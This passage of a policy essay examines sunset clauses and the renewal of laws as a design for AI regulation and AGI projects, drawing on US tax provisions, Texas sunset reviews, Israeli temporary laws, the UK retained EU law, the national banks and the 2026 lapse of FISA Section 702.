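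Making a law easier to pass by giving it an expiry date isn't always good. The chapter *Short-to medium-term residual effects* in *Law and the Limits of Government* (2013) explains temporary laws partly as a way to reduce opposition from citizens and leave later legislatures to face the political consequences. Legislators may also look less carefully at a law they expect to end. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) notes that legislators can compromise in other ways. In 2001, Congress repealed the estate tax, a tax on inherited wealth, for 2010 only, when it could instead have permanently exempted more estates. But opponents had campaigned so effectively against the "death tax" that they preferred even a temporary repeal to a compromise on the exemption.

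### Lobbying at each renewal

In the essay published by Forethought, MacAskill's worry about "jockeying for influence" at renewal is about a project to build AGI. Congress has repeatedly renewed some provisions of American tax law, which gives an idea of how such jockeying might look.

According to official lists that Kysar cites, 18 federal tax provisions were due to expire in 1990 and 69 in 2010. Lobbyists benefit from these deadlines. One said of temporary provisions that "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". The lobbyist described telling clients they would be lucky to get even a six-month extension, then getting them a year, after which the grateful clients signed on again. When a staff member asked a member of Congress why the provisions were not permanent, the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" In his 2011 budget, President Obama proposed making a tax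 credit for research permanent after nearly three decades of renewals. Senate Republicans wrote to ask that the credit be extended and improved instead.

Kysar argues that expiry dates let legislators extract more from interest groups. American law limits how much a donor can give a legislator at one time, so a legislator may collect more from a group that has to return every few years for a renewal. *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (Yin 2009) defends temporary laws and suggests that legislators can also pressure groups by threatening to repeal permanent ones. Kysar replies that this threat is weaker, because repealing a law is much harder than letting one expire.

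Gersen is less sure that total lobbying would rise. A group should pay less for a law that lasts a shorter time. Take a tax break worth $1 million a year to an industry that values each future year at 95 per cent of the year before. A permanent break is worth $20 million today, and a five-year break about $4.5 million. The industry has to lobby for renewal every five years, but the successive five-year breaks are together still worth $20 million today. But a cheaper law may attract smaller groups that could not afford to lobby for a permanent one. Gersen thinks this could increase the total waste, though it would also make lobbying less exclusive, and calls the calculation highly speculative.

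This arithmetic is a partial answer to MacAskill's objection, because countries would also jockey over a permanent agreement, mostly at the beginning, when its whole future is at stake. But Gersen assumes that the law is worth the same every year, which would probably not be true of an AGI project. When countries found the project, they may not know whether it will succeed. If it has succeeded by the first renewal, control over it could be worth many times what it was at the start, and the project's leaders would have far more resources to defend their position.

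At renewal, the parties would also know much more about who stands to gain. Kysar argues that people accept fair rules more easily when they cannot tell whom the rules will help, and that an expiry date makes future winners and losers easier to identify. The founders of an AGI project might agree to share its benefits equally because none of them knows who will need the help. By renewal, the strongest member would know that it could get more than an equal share. MacAskill's objection is therefore most serious in the case he raised it about, and weaker for an ordinary licensing law whose stakes grow slowly.

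Tax provisions are also an imperfect guide to AI regulation. Congress often made them temporary to get around its own budget rules, because a tax cut that ends early looks cheaper in official estimates. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, describes many of them as laws meant to be permanent. Yin disagrees about the accounting, because Congress has to count a temporary law's cost again at every renewal but never has to count the later costs of a permanent one. An AI licensing law would cost the treasury fairly little, so drafters would have less reason to use an expiry date to make it look cheaper. Kysar accepts that the case against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments.

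The lobbying would also differ. Firms that benefit from a tax credit have to win over both chambers and the president to keep it, whereas firms that dislike a licensing law with a reversion of 0 need only one of the three to refuse. They could concentrate their money on the most sympathetic of the three, while the law's supporters would have to win over all of them.

### Renewal bills as leverage

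The chambers in the worked example can bargain only over how strict the AI law will be, but those in a real legislature can also trade across subjects. The Senate loses most from a lapse to 0, so it might accept a tax cut or a road it doesn't want in return for the AI law's survival. The more damage a lapse would do, the more others can demand for preventing it.

Legislators call such a measure a must-pass bill. Kysar describes how members can add their own projects to the regular bill that extends expiring tax provisions. Early in 2010, Republican senators similarly added the retroactive renewal of expired provisions to a version of a jobs bill. Such trades can help a divided legislature pass legislation. But they also mean that members may renew an AI law for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, or delay its renewal over an unrelated dispute.

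Renewals also take up legislators' time. Gersen cites a study in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs. When the Price-Anderson Act on nuclear liability was about to expire and had taken over a House committee's work, an aide explained that members were "not the masters of our own fates". Still, Gersen does not think temporary laws necessarily require more effort from legislators overall. Legislators must pass the law again, but opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year of a three-year law when they can wait and block its renewal. This reduction in effort mostly disappears in the early years of a law that lasts ten years or more, because both sides will treat it much like a permanent law.

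A crowded legislative calendar can produce results that hardly anyone wants. Kysar imagines that in 2010 most members of Congress would like to tax only estates above $3.5 million, and that their second choice is no estate tax at all. When the repeal of the tax expires, the old law returns and taxes estates above $1 million. If a terrorist attack fills the autumn with urgent security bills, or if members cannot get a new bill past every procedural obstacle, the majority gets its least favoured option. The expiry date thus revives the choice of an earlier group of legislators, which is awkward for anyone who supports expiry dates on Jefferson's grounds that one generation should not bind the next.

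The imagined AI agency has no predecessor, so a lapse would not bring back an older AI law. But it could easily come up for renewal during an AI crisis, when legislators would have the least time to work out a good new version.

### Firms that cannot tell which rules will last

The possibility of a lapse affects firms long before the renewal vote. Suppose an AI company can spend $60 million on a testing centre that would save it $10 million a year in licensing costs for as long as the licensing law lasts. Under a permanent law, the centre pays for itself in six years. If the law has only four years left, the centre will save $40 million before the law expires. If renewal would add another four years, and the company ignores any savings after that, it should build the centre only if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least 50%.

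Kysar cites General Electric's annual report, in which the company warned investors that a valuable tax provision was due to expire at the end of 2008. Congress had extended the provision all four times it had previously come up for expiry, but the company still listed its possible end as a business risk. Temporary tax rules also lead people to pay for advice on moving income and deductions between years, which produces nothing of value.

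Some laws would fail completely if people could not rely on them. Kysar's example is Social Security, the American public pension system. Few workers could plan their retirement around a pension that might end after ten years. A promise to compensate people harmed by AI decades from now would have the same problem if it could expire.

A permanent law does not give firms complete certainty either, because a legislature can amend it at any time. American tax law has changed constantly, even the parts with no expiry date. With an expiry date, firms at least know when to expect a change. Oh also separates uncertainty about whether a law will be renewed from uncertainty about what it will say afterwards. In the worked example with a reversion of 0 and an agreeable president, firms can be confident that some licensing law will survive, but it might be at 4 or 8 depending on who drafts it. A company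 deciding whether to build a testing centre needs to know both whether the law will survive and where it will be set.

Oh suggests that outsiders can estimate the chance of renewal from how legislators voted on the original law and how the key positions have changed hands since. In the US, these positions include the president, the middle member of the House majority and the 60th senator, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster. Large companies could probably make such estimates, but a small developer would find it harder. The estimates would be of little use for a law with 12 years to run.

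An expiry date can also weaken a law while it is in force. Gersen notes that firms may respond less to a temporary law if it requires expensive changes and they doubt it will be renewed. An AI company might hire outside testers instead of building its own safety team, or do the minimum until the renewal vote. The law would then achieve less than a permanent version, and legislators who judged it by its results might let it lapse.

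## What a review before renewal can teach

Legislators often have to write a law before anyone knows how well it will work. Supporters of expiry dates argue that a temporary law is worth more in such cases, because its effects will be clearer by the renewal vote. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, call this an informational benefit of sunset clauses. Legislators gain this benefit only if they find out whether the law works and vote accordingly.

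### A two-period example

Suppose a country requires licences for powerful AI systems because legislators believe the systems would otherwise cause serious accidents. If they are right, the rule is worth +10 in each of two periods. If they are wrong, it holds back useful products with no benefit and is worth −10 in each period. The odds are even, and everyone learns the truth at the end of the first period. In that period the rule is worth 0 on average whether it is permanent or temporary, so the choice between a permanent and a temporary rule depends on the second period.

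A good permanent rule stays in force. If a permanent rule turns out to be bad, legislators try to repeal it but succeed only 20 per cent of the time, because any body with a veto can block them. They renew a good temporary rule with probability p and mistakenly renew a bad one 10 per cent of the time. Having no rule is worth 0.

| Second period | Permanent rule | Temporary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the rule is good | 10 | 10p |
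| Value if the rule is bad | −8 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 5p − 0.5 |

The temporary rule is better if p exceeds 0.3, so legislators could let two-thirds of good rules lapse and still do better than with permanent ones. This is because a bad permanent rule survives 80 per cent of the time.

The answer changes if a good rule is worth 100 a period, perhaps because it prevents a disaster, while a bad one is still worth −10. The second period is then worth 46 with a permanent rule and 50p − 0.5 with a temporary one, so the temporary rule is better only if p, the chance that a good rule is renewed, exceeds 0.93. If even one good rule in ten would lapse because of a deadlock or a crowded calendar, the permanent rule is better. Where a lapse would be very harmful, an expiry date is worth having only if a good law is nearly certain to be renewed.

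Drafters could make renewal easier, but that would help bad rules survive too. With the original numbers, the temporary version is better only if the renewal rate for good rules is more than 20 percentage points above the rate for bad ones. Even if legislators renewed every good rule, they would have to renew fewer than 80 per cent of the bad ones. If they learn nothing in the first period, they will renew both at the same rate and the expiry date will gain them nothing. With 100 at stake, the expiry date would then do harm, because a rule of unknown quality would be worth 45 on average and each lapse would lose that value.

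Legislators may also treat a law's existence as evidence in its favour. Motsenok and her colleagues asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis whether the state's security agency should be allowed to use physical measures when interrogating terrorism suspects. Some read that the policy was new and others that it had already been in force, for up to five years, but nobody was told whether it had worked. The participants were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one. Legislators might behave differently from members of the public answering a questionnaire, but Motsenok and her colleagues cite case studies by Finn and by Ip in which legislatures often extended counter-terrorism laws without new information or further debate.

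### How Texas reviews an agency

A formal sunset review is supposed to supply the missing information. In Texas, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint the members of the Sunset Advisory Commission, most of whom are legislators who will vote on the renewal bill. The Texas Comptroller puts the commission's staff at about 30, and they examine an average of 22 agencies every two years.

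In its report on itself, the agency also names problems that the review might solve. While the staff do their own research, they invite outside comments and keep them confidential, even from the agency and the commissioners, so a company can criticise its regulator without the regulator finding out. Comments sent after the staff publish their findings are generally public. After the hearing, the commission can propose to abolish the agency, continue it, merge it with another or change its powers. It can also order changes in how the agency runs, which need no new law. Its other proposals go into the renewal bill, and the legislature can remove them or add more.

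The Sunset Advisory Commission lists 16 sets of questions that the statute requires in every review. Reviewers must ask whether the agency has achieved its objectives, whether it duplicates the work of others, whether it could do its job with less burden on the public and whether abolishing it would cost the state federal funds. A recent addition requires reviewers to ask whether the agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them and how they affect its work.

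Most of these questions concern how well an agency is run. An agency could answer complaints promptly, keep its data secure and avoid conflicts of interest while enforcing a rule that prevents no harm. The question about objectives comes closest to testing whether the original law rested on a correct belief. To test this for the imagined AI licensing agency, reviewers would need to estimate how many accidents would have happened without licences, which the list does not explicitly require.

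### What the Texas numbers can show

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 while transferring their work or merging them with others. In the other 507 reviews, or about 84 per cent, the agency or programme carried on. This survival rate is rough, because the total counts some agencies several times, as they come up for review every 12 years or so, and includes a few bodies that cannot be abolished in this way. An agency's chance of ever being abolished is therefore higher than these numbers suggest.

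The work of an abolished agency may also continue. In 2025 the Sunset Advisory Commission found that the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision of its future. The legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued the agency, so it ended on 1 September. But a separate law moved the lottery to the state's general licensing department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029, with a limited review beforehand.

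The review usually leads to amendments. Texas has enacted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001. In two recent legislative sessions, it abolished 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and people, including guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. After a review in 2018–19, it cut the types of alcohol licence and permit from 75 to 36. The alcohol laws dated from 1935 and had changed little, although Texas had run sunset reviews for four decades.

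The 80 per cent figure shows that legislators usually agree with the commission. This is less impressive because ten of the commission's twelve members are legislators, who can drop proposals they expect their colleagues to reject. The figure also doesn't measure whether the changes worked.

The commission reports savings and extra revenue of $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar spent on it. Such figures can be uncertain. For example, the latest addition to the total is about $135 million in net savings that the commission expects from its 2024–25 reviews over the next five years. All of that is in the prison department, and most of it depends on the reviewers' own forecast that inmates will get places in rehabilitation programmes sooner. Nobody can yet know whether the prisons will achieve this.

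The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, argues that special interests use the process to enlarge the size and scope of government. It wants Texas to end the "must pass" status of renewal bills and have the commission concentrate on abolishing things. Its complaint fits the theory that a deadline gives bargaining power to anyone who can hold up a renewal. But if an agency has more powers after a review, that does not prove the review caused the increase, because the same legislators might have passed the new powers in another bill.

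Comparing states could help settle such questions. The Sunset Advisory Commission says that Colorado adopted the first process of this kind in 1976, Texas adopted the second, and 34 other states have since adopted some form of it. That leaves 14 states for comparison. But states chose whether to adopt it, and Texas did so when scandals had damaged public confidence in government. A state in that position might have cut its agencies anyway. States also use expiry dates in different ways, so comparing those with and without a "sunset law" can group different practices together. *Drafting Sunset Clauses in California Legislation* (Micheli, 2022) explains that California attaches expiry dates to single sections or chapters of its legal codes. Its legislators may do this to try out an idea or to see whether a contested bill works in practice. Reviewers then have a narrower question to answer than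 whether a whole agency should exist.

### Temporary laws in Israel

The evidence from Israel is about expiring laws rather than expiring agencies. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) combined several methods to test the common idea that legislators use temporary laws as experiments, trying a policy for a few years and then using the results to improve it. The study examined how the Knesset, Israel's parliament, used such laws in practice.

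The study found a large gap between theory and practice. Bar-Siman-Tov's earlier summary, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017), reported that the findings challenge the supposed link between temporary laws and better regulation. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49 per cent of the laws enacted by the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent of those enacted by the 19th.

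Politicians may want temporary laws for purposes other than learning how well they work. Bar-Siman-Tov told the Israeli news organisation Shomrim, for its article *The political turmoil*, that governments sometimes use them to overcome disagreements among their own members. Coalition partners who settle a dispute by making a law temporary have what they wanted once it passes, so they may have little interest in measuring its effects.

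The study also contradicts the belief that legislatures nearly always renew temporary laws, since most of those it covered had expired. This suggests that expiry dates can end policies, but a count of expired laws doesn't show whether legislators dropped a law because it failed, because the problem had passed or because they could not agree on a renewal. Most agencies in the Texas figures survive, which could mean that they deserved to or that legislators renew from habit. The two-period example requires separate renewal rates for good and bad laws, and neither set of figures provides them.

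### Reviews without an expiry date

American federal agencies also review regulations they have already issued, usually ones that aren't set to expire. This is called retrospective review, and every administration since Jimmy Carter's has attempted some version of it. Aldy's *Learning from Experience* (2014), written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, assessed the results.

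A count of completed reviews can be misleading. Under George W. Bush, the White House budget office chose 76 priority reforms from 189 nominations and listed 69 as complete by January 2009. The Mercatus Center's *Perspectives on Retrospective Review and Analysis* notes that many of the items were administrative steps. They included an "internal issue paper" and 16 reports, at least two of which concluded that the rules should stay as they were.

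Barack Obama's administration seemed to do better. From 2011 its agencies planned more than 650 reviews, and within about two years they finished over a third. More than 90 per cent of the finished reviews led to changes in the regulations. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who wants expiry dates in AI statutes, takes this as a sign that legislators probably make many mistakes too.

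But the agencies had chosen which rules to review. They had less than three months to draw up plans and then had to report progress every six months, and Aldy notes that these deadlines encouraged them to pick easy repairs and changes already under way. He checked 37 of the planned actions and found that the agencies had issued final rules on 25, but only 14 of those rules mentioned retrospective review. Most progress reports also gave no sign of a formal analysis of what a rule had achieved or cost. The 90 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an average regulation needs changing.

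Some of the changes were still valuable. The Department of Labor aligned its labels for hazardous chemicals with an international standard, a change it expected to save about $2.5 billion over five years. Aldy could not say how much of this value came from the reviews, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done without Obama's orders.

Aldy also examined the largest rules, typically those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The government's 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress listed 134 of these. Only eight came out of a retrospective review, and none included a plan for reviewing the new rule later. The lack of a plan matters because reviewers often cannot recover data that nobody collected at the start. Aldy recommends that agencies publish an evaluation method with some of their most important rules, using experiments or close substitutes where they can.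 ACUS's *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017) likewise stresses that agencies need information about how well alternative rules would work.

The imagined AI agency could follow this advice by starting to require licences for different types of system in different years and recording accidents from the beginning. Reviewers could then compare systems that already needed a licence with those that did not yet. If every company had to comply on the same day, reviewers could compare only the years before and after, and the technology would have changed a great deal between them.

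Even a well-designed review would reveal little about whether a law prevents rare disasters. Suppose that without licences there would be a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI catastrophe. There would still be about an 89 per cent chance of going 12 years without one, so a 12-year term without a catastrophe would be weak evidence either that the law had prevented anything or that the danger had never existed. Reviewers would have to rely on near misses and on tests of the systems. This is a problem for supporters of expiry dates, because laws against rare disasters are also the kind whose lapse could do the most harm.

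The choice of reviewer also affects the result. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* finds that the federal government has almost always asked the agency that issued a rule to review it, one rule at a time, focusing on its relevance and cost. That can help an agency tidy up a regulation, but it is poorly suited to drawing lessons from many rules. It also means that officials judge their own work. Aldy suggests giving the job to officials who did not write the rule and do not enforce it, and cites the economist Michael Greenstone's warning that "history is not kind to organizations that only engage in self-evaluation".

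Texas avoids both problems to some extent. Its reviewers work outside the agencies, and most of its professional licensing boards, including those for doctors, dentists, nurses and architects, come up for review in 2033. The reviewers can then compare how different boards handle the same tasks. In an earlier round, reviewers found serious backlogs in licensing and complaints at agencies regulating behavioural health, and the legislature put four of those agencies under one new council.

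### When thousands of rules expire together

Texas spreads its reviews over six rounds, with 10 to 34 in each. Other governments have tried to set expiry dates for thousands of rules at once, which leaves reviewers little time for any one of them.

The largest British attempt concerned retained EU law, the body of EU-derived rules that the United Kingdom kept in force after Brexit to avoid gaps in its law. A government bill would have revoked almost all of it at the end of 2023, except for the rules that ministers acted to preserve. Nobody had a complete list. The Department for Business and Trade's *Retained EU Law / Assimilated Law* (2022) began with 2,417 laws in June 2022. The Independent reported that the count had reached 4,800 by May 2023. The final total, in the UK government's *Retained EU law and assimilated law dashboard* (2022), was 6,921. Less than eight months before the deadline,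 departments had yet to identify about 2,000 laws, many of which could have expired without anyone considering them.

The government abandoned the plan on 10 May 2023 and replaced it with a list of about 600 laws to revoke. It admitted in *Regulatory Reform Update* (2023), a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, that the programme had become "more about reducing legal risk by preserving EU laws than prioritising meaningful reform". Officials who lack the time to judge each law can let everything expire or preserve everything to be safe. Either way, good and bad laws are treated the same, and the two-period example shows that an expiry date then has no informational benefit.

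Jacob Rees-Mogg, who had drawn up the original bill, accused the prime minister of breaking a promise and said that "the blob", a nickname for officials who resist change, had triumphed. His side has some merit, because the deadline did make departments search for laws they had lost track of, and some of the reform that followed was substantial. *The First Statutory Report on Retained EU Law* (Armstrong, 2024) reports that Parliament and ministers had revoked 20 per cent of the laws and amended another 11 per cent by 1 January 2024. The pace later slowed, and the UK government (2026) counted only 61 more laws revoked or reformed between its mid-2025 and January 2026 updates. But departments may have dealt with the easiest laws first, and a new government with other priorities had taken office in 2024.

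Armstrong also reports that ministers planned to keep 3,012 of the laws permanently. That is more than the government first thought existed, so the first version of the bill would have put at risk many laws that ministers wanted. Most of the special powers the final act gave ministers to change the remaining laws also had an expiry date. The Scottish Government's *Assimilated law (Retained EU law)* confirms that these powers ended in June 2026. Ministers who want further changes now have to use other legislation.

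The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried something similar. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, it issued a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless the department reviewed them in time. Most existing regulations would have had a first deadline five years after the rule took effect, then a review every ten years. If the department ran late, the secretary could extend a regulation once, for up to a year. The rule covered more than 17,000 regulations, according to McGuireWoods' *HHS Draws Curtain on the Healthcare Regulatory SUNSET Final Rule*. To review them all in five years, officials would have had to complete about 3,400 reviews a year.

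The department had taken less than three months to turn the proposal into a final rule, and almost all of the more than 500 written comments opposed it. Santa Clara County in California and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021, before the rule could take effect. The department postponed it twice and withdrew it in May 2022. HHS (2022) explained that the department had probably greatly underestimated the work involved and had misjudged how likely regulations were to expire. It concluded that the reviews would have drawn staff away from other work, and that automatic expiry could have caused confusion about which rules still applied. It also considered the expiry provision unlawful.

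HHS estimated that the withdrawal would save $69.9 million to $75.5 million a year, depending on the discount rate. The estimate counts the time that officials and the public would have spent on the reviews, but leaves out any benefit from removing bad regulations. The Biden administration also acknowledged that its policy priorities differed from its predecessor's. Its criticism of the workload is still convincing, because it does not depend on whether one wants more or less regulation. Since the rule never took effect, nobody can say how many useful regulations would have lapsed.

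The idea returned in April 2025, when President Trump ordered energy and environmental agencies to put expiry dates on their existing rules. Weykamp and Weber (2025) report that the aim was to make the agencies "reconsider every regulation", and that rules would by default expire on 30 September 2026. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission responded more narrowly, with a rule in October 2025 that put conditional one-year expiry dates on 53 regulations, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Sunsets 53 Regulations in Response to April Executive Order* (2025). The report describes the order as targeting outdated, redundant or unused rules. If an agency selects such rules carefully before it sets the dates, a lapse should do little damage, but the agency then does most of its learning before the expiry clause exists.

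In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out a rule under which regulations would expire unless the department extended them. The department could extend a regulation as often as it liked, but never to a date more than five years ahead. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July. The department withdrew it after receiving critical comments, as Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports, but a parallel proposal with the same goal could still lead to expiry dates. Under such a system the department would judge its own rules, and would have to do so again at least every five years.

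MacAskill's proposal could create the same kind of backlog by accident. If a legislature passed 40 major AI laws in two years and gave each a 20-year term, all 40 would come up for renewal within the same two years. Drafters could avoid this by varying the lengths of the terms, as the Texas schedule does for its agencies. But if the terms were measured in computation used, drafters could not fix the time between renewals in advance.

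## What has happened when laws and institutions came up for renewal

Madison warned Jefferson that factions could block a renewal as easily as a repeal. In 1811, when Madison was president, opponents of the national bank blocked its renewal by the narrowest possible margin in each house of Congress.

### Two national banks that lost their charters

Congress chartered the Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years. It was a mostly private company that kept the government's money, made loans to the government and issued banknotes. James Madison had opposed the charter as unconstitutional, but by 1811 he was president and his Treasury secretary, Albert Gallatin, wanted Congress to renew it. The House voted 65 to 64 to postpone the renewal bill indefinitely. The Senate split 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the bank, which closed in March.

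If the charter had been permanent, the bank's opponents would have had to pass a repeal through both houses and get Madison to sign it. They had just enough votes in Congress. Madison's signature was less certain, because he had long doubted the bank's legality but his administration depended on it.

The country went to war with Britain 15 months later without a national bank to borrow from. State-chartered banks multiplied, and in 1814 most of those outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver. The lack of a national bank was only part of the cause, since the war would have strained any banking system. But in 1816 Congress created a second national bank, again for 20 years, and Madison signed the bill. He had said the year before that long acceptance by the government and the public had settled the constitutional question. He was applying the doctrine of tacit assent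 from his letter to Jefferson to an institution that had already expired.

The Second Bank of the United States asked for renewal in 1832, four years early. The Senate passed a renewal bill 28 to 20, and the House passed it 107 to 85. President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Jackson then won re-election in a campaign where the bank was a leading issue, and the bank's federal charter expired in 1836.

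This case closely fits the theory of bargaining under a deadline. Majorities in both chambers wanted to keep the bank, but Jackson was content to let its charter expire, so a single veto was enough to end it. A veto could not have ended a bank with a permanent charter. Jackson also acted against the bank in 1833 by having the government's deposits moved to state banks, which he could have tried under a charter of any length.

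Opinions differ on whether the clause worked well here. An unelected institution with great economic power had to justify itself in public, and voters re-elected the president who wanted to close it, but their representatives in Congress had voted to keep it. A financial panic followed in 1837. Economic historians still dispute how much the bank's end contributed, since British interest rates and cotton prices also played a part. The United States then had no central bank until the twentieth century.

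### Fixed terms that ended, or might

When Congress tried again, with the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, it gave the 12 regional Reserve Banks the traditional 20-year charters. The banks opened in November 1914, so their charters would have run out in 1934. But in February 1927 Congress passed the McFadden Act, a law mostly about whether national banks could open branches. It also let the Reserve Banks continue unless Congress dissolved them, so they never faced a renewal vote.

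The timing mattered a great deal because in 1927 the economy was growing and the Federal Reserve had few powerful enemies. By 1934 thousands of American banks had failed, and many people blamed the Federal Reserve for not preventing the failures. A renewal vote that year would have forced Congress to decide what to do with an institution that had just performed badly, and might also have added the risk of a lapse to a banking crisis. Congress did reform the Federal Reserve without a deadline, in the banking acts of 1933 and 1935, but only after a catastrophe. Supporters of a new AI agency could use the 1927 tactic of waiting for a quiet year and removing the expiry date in a bill about something else.

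The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, has operated under fixed-term royal charters since 1927. The first lasted ten years, and the current one runs from 2017 to the end of 2027. The monarch grants each charter on the advice of ministers. Parliament debates the draft, but in practice the government decides what the charter contains. If the current charter expired without a replacement, the BBC would lose its legal basis.

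As the 2027 date approaches, people are debating whether to end fixed terms. Supporters of a permanent charter argue that every renewal gives ministers leverage over an organisation that reports on them. In 2015, as the previous charter neared its end, the government got the BBC to take on the cost of free television licences for people over 75, which the state had been paying. But the government also controls the licence fee, so it would keep some of this leverage under a permanent charter. Defenders of the deadline can point to the last renewal, when ministers abolished the BBC's governing trust and made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for regulating the BBC. A permanent charter with a review every ten years would be a compromise, but the BBC's existence would no longer depend on the review.

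### Swiss taxes

Most of the Swiss federal government's income comes from a direct tax on incomes and profits and a value-added tax. The constitution allows it to levy these taxes only until the end of 2035. Extending this power requires a constitutional amendment, approved by a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the country's member states. At the last vote, in March 2018, 84 per cent of voters and every canton approved an extension from the end of 2020 to the end of 2035.

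Swiss voters have rejected federal tax proposals before, even though hardly anyone would want the federation to lose more than half its revenue overnight, and the threat of a lapse is therefore not very credible. In June 1991 they rejected a package of federal tax reforms that included a value-added tax. The existing powers ran until the end of 1994, so the government had time to prepare another version, which voters approved in November 1993.

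Voters could safely refuse because the vote came three years before the expiry date. They could reject one proposal without shutting down the state, and the government could not present the choice as its own plan or chaos. The two-chamber example earlier assumed that a rejected bill leads straight to the reversion. With three years left, a rejected bill leads to another bill, so whoever writes the first one has less power. American legislators, by contrast, usually vote within weeks or days of the deadline, and sometimes after it.

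### American surveillance powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. The collection includes messages between those targets and Americans. Congress passed the law's predecessor, the Protect America Act, for 180 days in August 2007, let it expire in February 2008 and enacted Section 702 that July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

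Congress gave Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal. The early terms lasted between four and six years, but later ones were much shorter. An extension in the annual defence bill ran only to 19 April 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). The next renewal was for two years.

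Congress has generally used renewals to amend the section, the Congressional Research Service notes. The 2024 act required yearly training for Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents who search the collected data, and more oversight of searches involving politicians, journalists and religious groups. It also permanently barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target. House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in the act, and 147 House Democrats voted for it.

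But the same act also expanded the government's powers, adding drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may gather intelligence and widening the range of companies that must help them. As the bargaining theory predicts, a renewal bill gives both sides a chance to change the law, and the changes need not all restrain the state.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the online community anoni.net, cites FBI figures showing that searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The deadline accounts for only part of the decline, because the 2024 act wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had.

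Congress moved the next deadline from April 2026 to 12 June. At the start of June, the leading Republican and the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee seemed to support a further three-year extension. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official with no intelligence background, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats said they would rather let the law lapse than renew it under Pulte. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports that on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the three-year extension. Seven Republicans voted no. Several senators had long wanted stronger privacy rules.

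Six days later the House rejected even a short extension without changes, by 198 to 218. In Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, compares giving Pulte these powers to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Hours after the vote, Trump announced a different nominee for the permanent post. The vote may not have caused this, since Trump had already said that Pulte would not stay. But the Democrats were plainly using a surveillance deadline to bargain over an appointment, though the two were at least related because the director helps to run the programme.

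The surveillance continued after the lapse. A special surveillance court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and had last done so in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, existing orders, the companies' duty to obey them and the companies' protection from lawsuits all continue until the orders expire. Some legislators doubted that companies would keep co-operating, and Himes pointed out that nobody had tested the theory in court. However, the surveillance court had set a partial precedent after the Protect America Act expired in 2008, by holding that instructions issued under that act remained in force and that the court could still make companies comply.

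Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says the existing orders expire on 17 March 2027. The agencies will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, so keeping them all would take almost a thousand applications a day, and in practice the agencies would have to drop most of them.

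This delay works much like the winding-up year in Texas. It protects the agencies from a sudden stop, but it also makes voting against renewal easier. Senate Majority Leader John Thune warned that the programme would go "dark" on 12 June, but members who expected collection to continue for nine months had less reason to give way. The delay has probably improved the bargaining position of those who want reform. It has also kept a contested power in use without a current vote in its favour, which ought to trouble anyone who values expiry dates for requiring fresh consent.

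The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated the expiry of Section 702 in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). The intelligence agencies want it back, and the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relies on it, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). In early December 2026 Congress had not restored it, and its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) objects to this plan because the new majority would probably reform the programme. More than 25 civil society groups also oppose using the defence bill, and want agencies to need a warrant before they search for Americans' messages.

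### Lapses that few legislators wanted

Section 702 ended after recorded votes in which members knew the consequence. Other laws have lapsed even though nearly every legislator who voted on them wanted to keep them.

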